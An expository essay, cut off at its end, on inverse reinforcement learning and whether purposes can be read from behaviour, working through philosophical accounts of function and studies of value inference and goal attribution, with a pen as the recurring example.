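If a pen's function were whatever it is disposed to do under normal conditions, regardless of its history, then leaking would be a function of a cracked pen, which leaks under any conditions we would call normal. Millikan also doubts that anyone can say which conditions are normal without looking at history. Her desk lamp gives light when she presses the switch, but not under water or at 1000 degrees, and it would be circular to define normal conditions as those in which the lamp works properly. Average conditions don't work either. If someone threw every mouse except one into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of space, and the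 remaining mouse's main disposition under them would presumably be to explode. She argues that we have to refer at least to the conditions in which mice have lived in the past. IRL works from behaviour and has no record of this kind, so it can't tell a fault from a preference.

Her account has the odd consequence that an exact copy of a good pen, if molecules formed it by accident, would have no function, even if it wrote perfectly. Millikan accepts this even for an accidental copy of a person, whose heart would not be *for* pumping blood. She compares that heart to fool's gold, which fools even people who know what "gold" means. She also distinguishes having a function from merely functioning as something, the way a rock can function as a paperweight. By this reasoning, the accidental pen would merely function as a pen for the first person who picked it up. That seems strict if users as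 well as makers can give things purposes, and we need an account of how users do it.

### The vending machine that went to Panama

The philosopher John Searle distinguishes between original and derived intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something. On his view, a person's thought about Peru has original intentionality because it is about Peru regardless of how anyone else interprets it. An encyclopedia entry is about Peru only because people write and read it that way, so its intentionality is derived, as is that of computers.

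Dennett's reply starts with an American-made drinks machine whose coin mechanism goes into a certain internal state whenever it accepts a coin. We say that this state means "here is a US quarter", and that the machine has made a mistake if it accepts a worthless metal disc. Then someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines can't tell the two apart. The mechanism works as before, but people now want the machine to take quarter-balboas, and that change alone makes the quarter-balboa the right coin and a US quarter a dud.

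Dennett also considers when the change takes place. If the local Pepsi franchise chose the machine because it can recognise quarter-balboas, he counts the first one it accepts as a correct identification. If the machine arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, although somebody may notice at once that it is useful and start using it. Dennett follows Millikan here. The example shows how a user can give a thing a function by selecting it for something it can do. A pen could gain a function this way if someone kept it on a windowsill because it was the right length to prop the window open.

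An IRL analyst who watched the machine in both countries would see it accept the same discs and infer the same reward for doing so. She would be right that the machine itself had not changed, but she couldn't tell which discs it had accepted by mistake, just as she couldn't tell that the pen was broken.

Searle's allies can agree with all of this. When Dennett raised a case like this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, Fodor said it was irrelevant because artefacts have only derived intentionality. Searle's allies disagree with Dennett when he applies the same rules to people.

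### Whether human purposes are derived as well

Dennett imagines someone who hibernates until 2401 so that she can see the twenty-fifth century. She sleeps inside a giant robot that has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with rival robots. She can't steer it while she sleeps, so she builds it to make its own plans. Some of these may go against her interests, and another robot might persuade it to give up its mission. If artefacts can have only derived purposes, the robot has no purposes except those it gets from her. Dennett argues that we are in the same position, using Richard Dawkins's description of living things as survival machines, which natural selection has shaped in ways that preserve their genes. If the robot's purposes are derived from its owner's, then ours are derived from those of our genes.

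Genes can't plan or represent anything, so on this account real purposes depend on figurative ones. Dennett raises this difficulty himself, and answers that natural selection can favour a feature for one reason rather than another even though nobody has the reason in mind. Hearts, for example, spread because they pumped blood, not because of their rhythm. Dennett takes the title of *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”* from a nineteenth-century critic, who complained that on Darwin's theory one could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks this is what Darwin discovered.

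A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. Cuckoos do this because it gets rid of rivals for food, but the chick surely doesn't know that. The example supports Dennett's claim that behaviour can have a purpose no creature has in mind. It also shows that a creature need not want what its behaviour is for, and on the fourth view the same is true of the pen.

Dennett's argument works well against anyone who thinks people must have a source of meaning that no mindless process could have given them. It does much less to show that people are like pens, because it concerns only where a purpose came from. A pen also depends on people to keep its purpose. If everyone stopped writing by hand and factories kept making pens, but for stirring paint, the new pens would be for stirring paint even if they were identical to the old ones. A change in other people's plans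 could not alter what a person wants in this way. Dennett says we can learn to ignore the preservation of our genes and work out our own idea of the highest good. A person who does this has purposes of her own, wherever her capacity to form them came from.

By this standard, the robot also looks more like a person than a pen once it has taken up century-long projects that its owner would have hated. Fred Dretske, a philosopher who otherwise sided with Searle on machines, conceded part of this. He thought an artefact can't have original intentionality when it is made but can acquire it through learning. Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of the learning period, so Dretske can't say when a state's meaning becomes fixed.

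Dennett holds that when two accounts of a function are equally well supported, there is no deeper fact about which is right, and he says the same of the patterns that Jones and Brown bet on. A frog snaps at flies, but it will also snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. Snapping at the pellet is a mistake if the frog is after flies, but not if it is after small dark moving things. A record of its behaviour fits the second account at least as well, since that account needs no mistakes. The history of frogs is evidence against the second account, because pellets never fed a frog, but it may not show whether the frog is after flies or food.

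### Reading people's preferences from their rooms

If a pen's purpose belongs to people, IRL can still use the pen as evidence about those people. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into an algorithm. In its main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The robot has never seen Alice act, but she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

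The robot assumes that Alice's reward depends on a list of features, such as the number of broken vases. Write θ for the weights that she gives to these features and s₀ for the state in which the robot finds the room. The probability of finding the room like this is

p(s₀ | θ) = sum of p(history | θ) over all histories that end in s₀

where a history is a sequence of states and actions that starts some fixed number of steps ago. The probability of each history comes from the same kind of noisy-choice model as in ordinary IRL. The algorithm then adjusts θ, a little at a time, to make the present state more probable. For each adjustment, it works out how ordinary IRL would change θ if it had observed a particular history. It then averages these changes over all the possible histories, giving more weight to the more probable ones. In effect, the robot applies IRL to films that nobody made.

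If Alice didn't care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now, and if she wanted it broken, she would certainly have broken it. The intact vase is therefore evidence that she wants it intact. The carpet is much less informative, because it would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains the principle in terms of effort. Apples don't get into a basket on their own, so a basket of apples beside a tree suggests that someone wants apples. A vase gathers dust under almost any reward function, so a dusty vase doesn't suggest that anyone likes dust.

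In 2019 Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in gridworlds, which are toy environments made of a few squares. The robot knew in advance how everything in them worked and which features might matter. It avoided the vase. In a world with two apples in a basket and no instructions, it picked more apples. For comparison, they tested a second robot that was penalised for any departure from the original state. It left the apples alone, but in a room with a moving toy train, it immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place.

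The algorithm failed in a room where the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase was therefore no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot walked over it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered starting points from which she would have passed the vase. The results also depended on how long the robot assumed Alice had been active. Two apples after a few steps suggest that she wants apples, but two after a hundred steps suggest that she hardly cares. More fundamentally, Shah and colleagues note that the algorithm would not infer our preference for an atmosphere with oxygen, because people didn't put the oxygen there.

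*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* did not show how to handle worlds too large for a computer to consider every history. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to simulate backwards from the present state. Their program then simulated forwards from the past state it had reached, and adjusted the reward until the two simulations agreed. They tested it on simulated bodies, including a simplified cheetah with one front leg and one back leg, using snapshots of a program that already performed the task well.

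From a single snapshot of the cheetah running forwards, the method scored 4,591 on average, compared with 13,236 for the original program. A much simpler method, which rewards the cheetah for resembling the snapshot, scored 6,466, but the difference between the two methods could be chance because each was run only three times. For running backwards, the simpler method scored clearly higher, at 12,443 to 5,730. But for balancing on the front leg, the full method was the only one using snapshots alone that came close to copying the skill. Lindner and colleagues found the backward models hard to train, and they warn that their method assumes a single person has shaped the scene.

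Other papers combine this evidence with other kinds. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the present state as if people had chosen it from all the possible states, so a robot can learn from an untrodden carpet in the same framework it uses to learn from praise and punishment. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a robot receives a vague instruction such as "Prepare an apple" and a few recordings of earlier behaviour, and looks for the preference that best fits the instruction, the recordings and its present surroundings.

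### A capped pen on a desk

We can apply the same reasoning to a capped pen. Suppose its owner has had three chances to cap or uncap it, and doing either takes 2 units of effort. Leaving the pen capped is worth 4, 0 or −4 to her, where −4 means she likes her pens open. To simplify the calculation, we treat each chance as a separate noisy choice in which she considers only the effort and whether the pen ends up capped.

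If she is indifferent, she changes the cap at each chance with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. Suppose the pen starts uncapped. Four histories then end with the cap on. In three of them, she puts it on at the first, second or third chance and otherwise leaves it alone, and each has a probability of about 0.09. In the fourth, she puts it on, takes it off and puts it on again, with a probability of about 0.002. The total is about 0.28, and the other figures come from similar sums.

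| Worth of a capped pen to the owner | Probability of finding it capped if it began uncapped | Probability of finding it capped if it began capped |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| −4 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

If the analyst first found the three attitudes equally plausible and knows that the pen started uncapped, she should now be about 78 per cent confident that the owner wants it capped. If it came from the shop with its cap on, she should be only 58 per cent confident. If the owner has also been on holiday ever since buying it, she has had no chance to change the cap, so the pen would be capped whatever she wanted and would be as uninformative as the vase in the far corner.

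The cap is also evidence about the manufacturer, who paid for it, presumably because customers dislike dried-out pens. A leak is more like dust, because it happens without anyone's effort. But if someone has put a saucer under the leaking pen, we can infer that she minds ink on the desk and probably that she still wants the pen. Inferences from a capped pen are weaker in a shared office, because the cap may be evidence only about the last person who used it.

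### The pen, or the writer with the pen

These calculations treat the owner as the agent and the pen as part of her environment. The analyst chose this division before starting, since IRL methods generally take information about the environment as given, as McGregor and colleagues note. If the analyst instead treated the pen alone as the agent, capping would be something that happens to it. Capping would be an action, as would each stroke of a letter, if the agent were the writer and the pen together.

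Treating the writer and her pen as a single system is often convenient for describing writing, because the hand and the pen move together. But this doesn't mean the pen shares the writer's goal. If she hands it to someone else, he will use it to write whatever he likes.

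## Whether behaviour alone can tell an agent from a mechanism

An analyst can't tell whether a pen or its owner wants something just by filming them, however long she films. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. She also needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions, and she can't get that assumption from the behaviour.

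### Three accounts of a clicking pen

Mindermann and Armstrong give the analyst far more information than any real observer has. She knows the system's complete policy, which specifies what it will do in every state, so further observation would teach her nothing. She must split this policy into a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the system's rationality, biases and incompetence. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π, which means that something that wanted what R rewards and planned as p describes would behave exactly as this system does.

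Take a retractable pen, and describe each moment only by whether a thumb has just clicked the button. The pen's policy is to toggle its point when clicked and to hold still otherwise. Mindermann and Armstrong's construction gives three pairs that are compatible with it:

- **The indifferent pair.** The planner returns "toggle when clicked, otherwise hold" whatever reward function it receives, and the reward is zero for everything.
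- **The greedy pair.** The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for toggling when clicked and for holding still when not, and 0 for anything else.
- **The contrary pair.** The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward is −1 for toggling when clicked and for holding still when not, and 0 for anything else.

According to the greedy pair, the pen likes answering clicks and is perfectly good at getting what it likes. According to the contrary pair, it hates answering clicks and always does what it hates. According to the indifferent pair, it wants nothing. Its planner ignores the reward and is just a fixed rule from clicks to movements, so this pair describes a device, even though it uses the words "planner" and "reward".

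If we replace the pen's policy with a driver's, the indifferent pair describes a woman who brakes for pedestrians, and would do so on any road, without caring about pedestrians or anything else. Observing more of her driving can't refute this account, because it already predicts all her driving correctly.

The general theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. Mindermann and Armstrong call the one-line proof trivial. For any policy π, there is a planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given, so π is compatible with all of them.

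We can see how little the behaviour contributes by counting planners for the pen. Suppose the reward for each of its two actions, in each of its two states, is either 0 or 1. There are then 16 reward functions, four possible policies and 4¹⁶ planners, or about 4.3 billion. For each reward function, a quarter of the planners return the pen's actual policy. If the analyst initially thought all planners were equally likely, whatever the reward, learning the pen's whole policy would not change her opinion about its reward.

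This ambiguity differs from the ones that Ng and Russell found. Some of theirs are harmless, such as the scale of the rewards. Others arise because the system never faced a choice that would distinguish one set of rewards from another, and an analyst can remove those by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. Neither point helps if she doesn't know how well the system plans.

The ambiguity can also harm the people whose values are being inferred, if someone acts on the result. Suppose a robot has to keep or throw away its owner's old pen, and knows only that she values one outcome at 1 and the other at −1. Whichever it chooses, it may leave her 2 units worse off than she could have been. If it tosses a coin, it leaves her 1 unit worse off on average, whatever she wants. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, in general,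 no policy can guarantee a loss below half of the worst possible one. They also see the problem as an example of Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

The contrary pair looks contrived, and an obvious response is to prefer the simplest account. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of a thing.

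A short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns any compatible pair, including the one we would consider correct, into the policy. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, because the pair and the instruction together describe the policy.

Adding the instruction "ignore the reward and do this" to the policy gives the indifferent planner, and its reward of zero takes almost nothing to write down. Adding "give 1 to whatever this policy does and 0 to the rest" gives the reward function of the greedy pair, whose planner needs only a loop that compares rewards and keeps the highest. Two minus signs turn the greedy pair into the contrary one. All three pairs are therefore only slightly more complex than the policy, so they are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

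We can also apply the two minus signs to the account we would like to accept. If a driver wants to spare pedestrians and is a little careless, her behaviour also fits an account of nearly the same length in which she wants to hit them and is very bad at it.

The size of this slight difference in length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair is the single character 0 and every other pair takes pages to write. The result holds only for languages that can express these basic operations briefly, as ordinary languages can.

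So far, simplicity only fails to choose between accounts. Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that it would choose wrongly for people, because any account of a person that we would accept is probably much more complex than these three. They present this as a conjecture, based partly on how much detail an account of human bias has to contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. To describe the planner behind this, we would have to say how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and a person's judgements of her own values can change with the order of the questions. An account of someone's biases therefore contains information about whoever wrote it that isn't in the policy.

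If they are right, the analyst is unlikely to favour the intended account. If that account is only 50 bits longer than the indifferent pair, and she halves her prior for each extra bit, she will favour the indifferent pair by about 10¹⁵ to 1. No observation will change this ratio, because both accounts fit every observation.

We wouldn't mind this result for the pen, since most of us think it wants nothing. But the same reasoning would also lead us to say that the person clicking the pen wants nothing.

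The greedy pair does extra computation that its length doesn't reflect. To find the reward for each possible action, it has to work out what the policy would do each time, so the pen's rule runs twice at every moment. But counting running time as well as length would not exclude such pairs, as Mindermann and Armstrong explain in an appendix to the paper. The indifferent pair runs the policy only once, and if the greedy planner can read the program that computes the reward, a short addition lets it recognise a reward of this kind and run the policy directly. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward alone doesn't help either, because one of the two is trivial in each pair. Requiring both to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of the states and the greedy pair in the rest.

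Rohin Shah, who introduced a post by Armstrong on the same result, pointed out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It doesn't clearly extend to every machine learning technique for favouring simple models, though he thought it suggested that those techniques would fail too.

### Adding assumptions

Mindermann and Armstrong don't conclude that IRL is hopeless. People often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes, although the theorem applies to them as much as to a computer. They must therefore share assumptions beyond simplicity that they didn't learn from observation. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

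Some readers of Armstrong's post thought such assumptions were easy to find. One wrote that he had picked up a knife in the kitchen that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. On the contrary account he wanted to stab himself, and on the indifferent account he didn't mind either way. He thought this was enough to discard both accounts. Armstrong accepted that a few obvious constraints would rule out the accounts in his post. But he thought a great many other reward functions would remain, many simpler than the right one, and he wanted to see the constraints written out before he trusted them.

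The reader's argument works for the sandwich because we assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want. If we assume the same of the pen, we can reject the contrary account, but we still conclude that the pen wants to answer clicks and does so flawlessly. Assuming competence helps us choose a reward function for a system once we have decided that it has one, but we need another assumption to decide which systems to treat as planners.

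The causal test of Kenton and colleagues could supply that assumption. Unlike a pen, a person changes what she does when the consequences change, and any observer can record this difference. The theorem is consistent with this, but an indifferent planner can reproduce a person's adaptations along with the rest of her behaviour, much as Block's lookup table reproduces conversation. "Whatever adapts has wants" is therefore a normative assumption too. It is more plausible than most, but observation alone can't establish it.

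### Looking inside the system

Another reply is that we can study how the system works as well as what it does. In the same paper's appendices, Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house of kings and tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. Both explanations fit the call, although their reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

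If Alice ran on a program that we could read, we might find that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, which would suggest that she wants the money. We might instead find that she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half, which would suggest that she wants Bob. Either conclusion assumes that the quantity we read as her chance of winning really represents it. Justifying that assumption is what philosophers call the symbol grounding problem, and it is harder for a brain, where nobody has labelled the quantities. If Alice were human, we could watch her play other hands, such as one where she already knew Bob's cards, but we would also need many normative assumptions to interpret those.

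In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent whose entire program we know. It starts by pressing button B(0), and switches between B(0) and B(1) whenever an outsider presses a third button, X. We could say that it wants to press B(0) and X overrides its will, that it wants to press B(1) and X frees it from a constraint, or that X changes what it likes. If the agent were a person, X might be coercive brain surgery, a release from annoying social obligations or a change of taste, and we would care a great deal which it was.

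A retractable pen is much the same machine, with a thumb on X. We could say a click forces the point out against the pen's will, lets the pen extend the point as it already wanted to, or makes the pen want to be open. But the spring and collar completely explain the movement, and they contain nothing we would be tempted to call an estimate or a goal. Looking inside therefore works well for the pen, but helps much less with the brain of the person who clicks it.

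### Learning the planner from data

The third reply is to learn from examples how people plan, instead of assuming it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. She probably underestimated the work. An analyst who instead assumes that she overvalues the short term might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night. A robot acting on that conclusion might delete the paper so that she could enjoy writing it again.

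Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 gridworlds, where seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. One demonstrator planned perfectly and five had biases, such as seeing only nearby rewards or being overconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a noisy version, for 12 in all. A neural network served as the planner, and the program learned from 8,000 policies. The researchers then planned optimally with each inferred reward function and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward the resulting plan earned.

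| How the program treated the planner | Average over all 12 demonstrators | Perfect demonstrator | Perfect demonstrator with Boltzmann noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed that it was optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Assumed Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learned it from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
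| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from nothing | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only when the program had some known rewards or started with a nearly rational planner. Otherwise, the rewards it inferred were almost useless, as we would expect from the theorem.

That program nevertheless predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfect demonstrator's actions, against 63.6 per cent for the program that started from an optimal planner. Neither figure is high, partly because several actions are often equally good. Its combination of planner and reward fitted the behaviour well, but the reward was no use to anyone who wanted to help the demonstrator. This is awkward for Dennett's view, because the program that predicted better was wrong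 about what the demonstrator wanted.

Shah and colleagues described their findings as mixed. When they replaced the neural network with an exact model of planning, they recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward for the perfect demonstrator, so using an approximate network lost more reward than learning the biases gained. They also had no human data.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, dropped the planner and trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards. On the gridworld tests from 2019, it came close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator. They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. The only demonstrations were gestures in which the arm reached towards the goal without touching the object. On a scale where 0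 means the object got no closer to the goal and 1 means it was there throughout, a robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards and about zero for methods that imitate the demonstrator.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their method infers rewards as well as the behaviour allows if the new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples. Most of their experiments used 1,280 training tasks, each with 10,000 situations labelled with the correct reward, which the simulator can compute for any situation. Nobody can look up the correct reward for a person, so someone has to judge what the people in the examples wanted, and those judgements introduce the normative assumptions. A network trained only on examples with goals would presumably assign a goal to the pen too.

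Other researchers have asked how wrong an assumed planner can be before the results become useless, and Schwarzer and colleagues summarise two discouraging answers. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function. The Boltzmann model, for instance, reliably identifies the best policies only if the system takes its best actions most often. Hong and colleagues showed in 2023 that when actions can vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, a tiny error in the model can produce an enormous error in the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that an analyst with the wrong model still gets a well-defined reward function, but it need not be the agent's.

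*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more encouraging about small errors. It assumes that some reward function close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour. This covers a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal, or one who chooses more randomly than the analyst supposed, which looks the same as having weaker preferences. The inferred reward then works in new environments about as well as the demonstrator would, apart from the usual estimation error. But the theory needs some randomness in the demonstrator's behaviour to identify the reward, so it can't be applied to a pen that toggles every time.

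### How infants and adults attribute goals

Psychologists have studied the assumptions people use. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle. Of the 34 students they asked to write down what happened, only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. Viewers typically see the large triangle chasing the small triangle and the circle as they try to get away. The shapes have no faces or limbs, so viewers must be relying on how the shapes move.

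This tendency starts early. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of this research, reports that babies only a few days old turn towards simple shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed.

Older infants have more specific expectations. Psychologists measure these by looking time, since infants tend to look longer at events they didn't expect. In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed infants of five and nine months a hand reaching repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. She then swapped the toys. As Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) explain in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left again, now for the bear, than when it reached right for the ball. They apparently expected the hand to go for the same toy, even though reaching left looked more like the earlier reaches. Infants did not show this pattern when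 a rod touched the toys instead of a hand. However, infants in later studies attributed a preference to a plain box that seemed to move by itself.

In 1995, György Gergely and colleagues studied 12-month-old infants' expectations about efficiency by showing them a small circle that jumped over an obstacle to reach a large circle. When the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants were surprised if the small circle still jumped, but not if it went straight across. If the small circle had been jumping over nothing from the start, the infants formed no expectation about what it would do next, whereas IRL would have inferred a reward for jumping.

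Infants also seem to judge how much a person values a goal. *Dangerous Ground* reports that between 12 and 15 months, infants expect others to avoid unnecessary danger (here, the height of a possible fall). When someone accepts the danger to reach a goal, infants infer that the person values the goal. The paper's explanation is that infants have a model of how people plan and use it to infer values from actions, which is roughly what IRL does.

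Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum made this explanation precise for adults in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). People watched a figure move through a simple maze with several possible goals and judged, partway along its path, where it was heading. Their judgements closely matched those of a program that used Bayes's rule to infer the goal, on the assumption that the figure was a rational but noisy planner. The experiment is good evidence that adults assume a planner of roughly this kind, but it can't show that the assumption is true, because the people and the program both started from it.

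Gandhi and colleagues turned the infant experiments into a test for machines. In each episode a simple shape moves around a grid eight times, and the machine is then given two possible next events, one more plausible than the other. It passes if its predictions are less accurate for the less plausible one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The researchers trained three neural networks on thousands of simpler episodes. All three averaged between 82 and 89 per cent at predicting efficient movement, but they scored 26, 48 and 48 per cent on the test modelled on Woodward's experiment.

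The network that scored 26 per cent had learned that the shape preferred a place, when it should have learned that the shape preferred an object. Both explanations fitted the eight movements the network was shown, so it had only generalised differently from an infant. Unlike infants, two of the networks also kept predicting efficient movement from shapes that had been taking pointless detours.

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, gave the same tests to 11-month-olds and found that they expected actions to be directed towards objects. Machines might still be able to acquire such expectations. Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions* (2022), came closer to the infants' responses with a newer type of network, though they still found problems when they examined its errors. *Solving the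 Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) instead built assumptions about agents and their preferences into the model from the start.

### Whether shared expectations justify an attribution

These experiments reveal some of the shared assumptions. People expect agents to take efficient routes and to keep wanting the same objects. They also have a rough sense of when to apply these expectations, based on cues such as whether a thing moves by itself. This explains why nearly everyone agrees that the driver wants to avoid pedestrians and that the pen wants nothing, but it doesn't show that they are right.

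Viewers of Heider and Simmel's film agreed about what its moving shapes wanted, though the shapes wanted nothing. The viewers may only have been telling the story the film suggested, and Heider and Simmel did plan the movements. But the film still gives us a reason for caution, because it shows that an object can display the cues of wanting without wanting anything.

The success of our expectations can justify trusting the predictions we make from them, but it gives us no reason to prefer one compatible pair over another. If a woman says that she is thirsty and we bring her a glass of water, she usually drinks it and thanks us, as we expect. An account on which she hates water, hates thanking people, and always does what she hates predicts the same behaviour, because her thanks are part of her policy too.

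A better defence is that the shared expectations are part of what we mean by "want". We learn the word from examples, such as a dog at the door or a child reaching for a cup, and apply it to whatever resembles them in the right ways. Someone who looks for water, drinks it and is glad to have it is the kind of person we call thirsty. On this view, the contrary account of her is a misuse of the word, so we can reject it without further evidence.

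This defence justifies the clear cases, but it implies that if another species grouped behaviour differently, we couldn't say it was wrong about wants, only that it was talking about something else. The examples also leave many human cases open, such as whether the student with the late paper misjudged the work or secretly preferred to do something else, and people from different cultures may well answer differently. An analyst who uses IRL on people has to settle thousands of such cases, and for many there may be no shared expectation to appeal to.

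The pen on the desk is an easy case because, like Woodward's rod, it moves when a hand moves it. A pen that moved across the desk by itself and went around a coffee cup to reach the paper would be a harder case, because most people would immediately think it wanted something. They might change their minds if they found a magnet under the desk.

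## How to test a reward explanation against a mechanical one

IRL in its usual form doesn't compare a reward explanation with one that involves no reward, so it returns a reward function even for a pen that moves only because somebody is dragging a magnet under the desk. To conclude "no reward", it needs a null hypothesis to compare with the reward explanation. The natural candidate is a device, a fixed rule from inputs to outputs with no goal in the description. The zero reward isn't a suitable null hypothesis because under noisy choice it fits the pen's movement very badly.

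### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, built this comparison from Dennett's physical and intentional stances, leaving the design stance aside. They take a large family of devices and give each one a weight for how plausible it is beforehand. They then compute how probable the observed actions are under each device, and the weighted average of these probabilities is M_d. A family of agents, one for each candidate goal, gives M_g in the same way. If the analyst starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

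P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Each side is an average, so one member that fits perfectly isn't enough to give its family the higher score. The larger the family, the less weight that member usually has.

The experiments use a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent in the agent family has one of the four balloons as its goal. It takes a best step towards that balloon except for some fraction ε of the time, and the calculation averages over ε from 0 to 1. The devices react only to the kind of cell in front of the triangle and to its last move. There are six kinds of cell and four moves, which makes 24 situations and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. The devices may err some of the time too.

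Orseau and colleagues chose the triangle's path and scored it by the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so lower scores are better. A difference of 7 corresponds to odds of about 1,100 to 1.

| Path of the triangle | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
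| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The slow trip to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's, because a system that sees only the cell ahead would rarely get there. In the fifth row, the agents could change goals along the way. If they couldn't, their score was 92.1, and the device explanation would have won. When the device explanation wins, it may therefore only mean that the analyst considered too few kinds of agents.

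The second row has a similar weakness. Orseau and colleagues remark that we might say the triangle is avoiding walls, but that this is less appealing than the rule "turn right at a wall". Their figures don't test this, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals. In the last row, the formula gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device. But both families did worse than random guessing, which would score 138.6 over the hundred moves, so the device was only the better of two bad explanations.

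They also discuss three examples without calculating anything. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws do that directly. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. Its mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" takes four words, so by this test it looks like an agent, though anyone who thinks that values require planning would disagree.

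We can apply the same formulas to a film of a pen. Suppose the pen could stay or roll in each frame, and it stays for a hundred frames. A device that stays with probability p would do this with probability p¹⁰⁰, which averages 1/101 over all values of p. An agent that wants to be on the desk and errs with probability ε would also do this with probability 1/101, averaged over ε. The probability that the pen is an agent therefore remains one half. This improves on ordinary IRL, in which the same film looks like overwhelming evidence of a preference.

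The improvement is fragile. Suppose the desk has eight cells in a row, any of which could be the pen's goal, and the pen could move left, stay or move right. The probability of a hundred stays in one of the middle cells is 1/5,151 for the devices, averaged over all ways of dividing the probability among the three actions, and about 1/808 for the agents. The formula now favours an agent by about 6 to 1, and by about 63 to 1 after a thousand frames, so the longer the analyst films an untouched pen, the more confident she becomes of the wrong answer.

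### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

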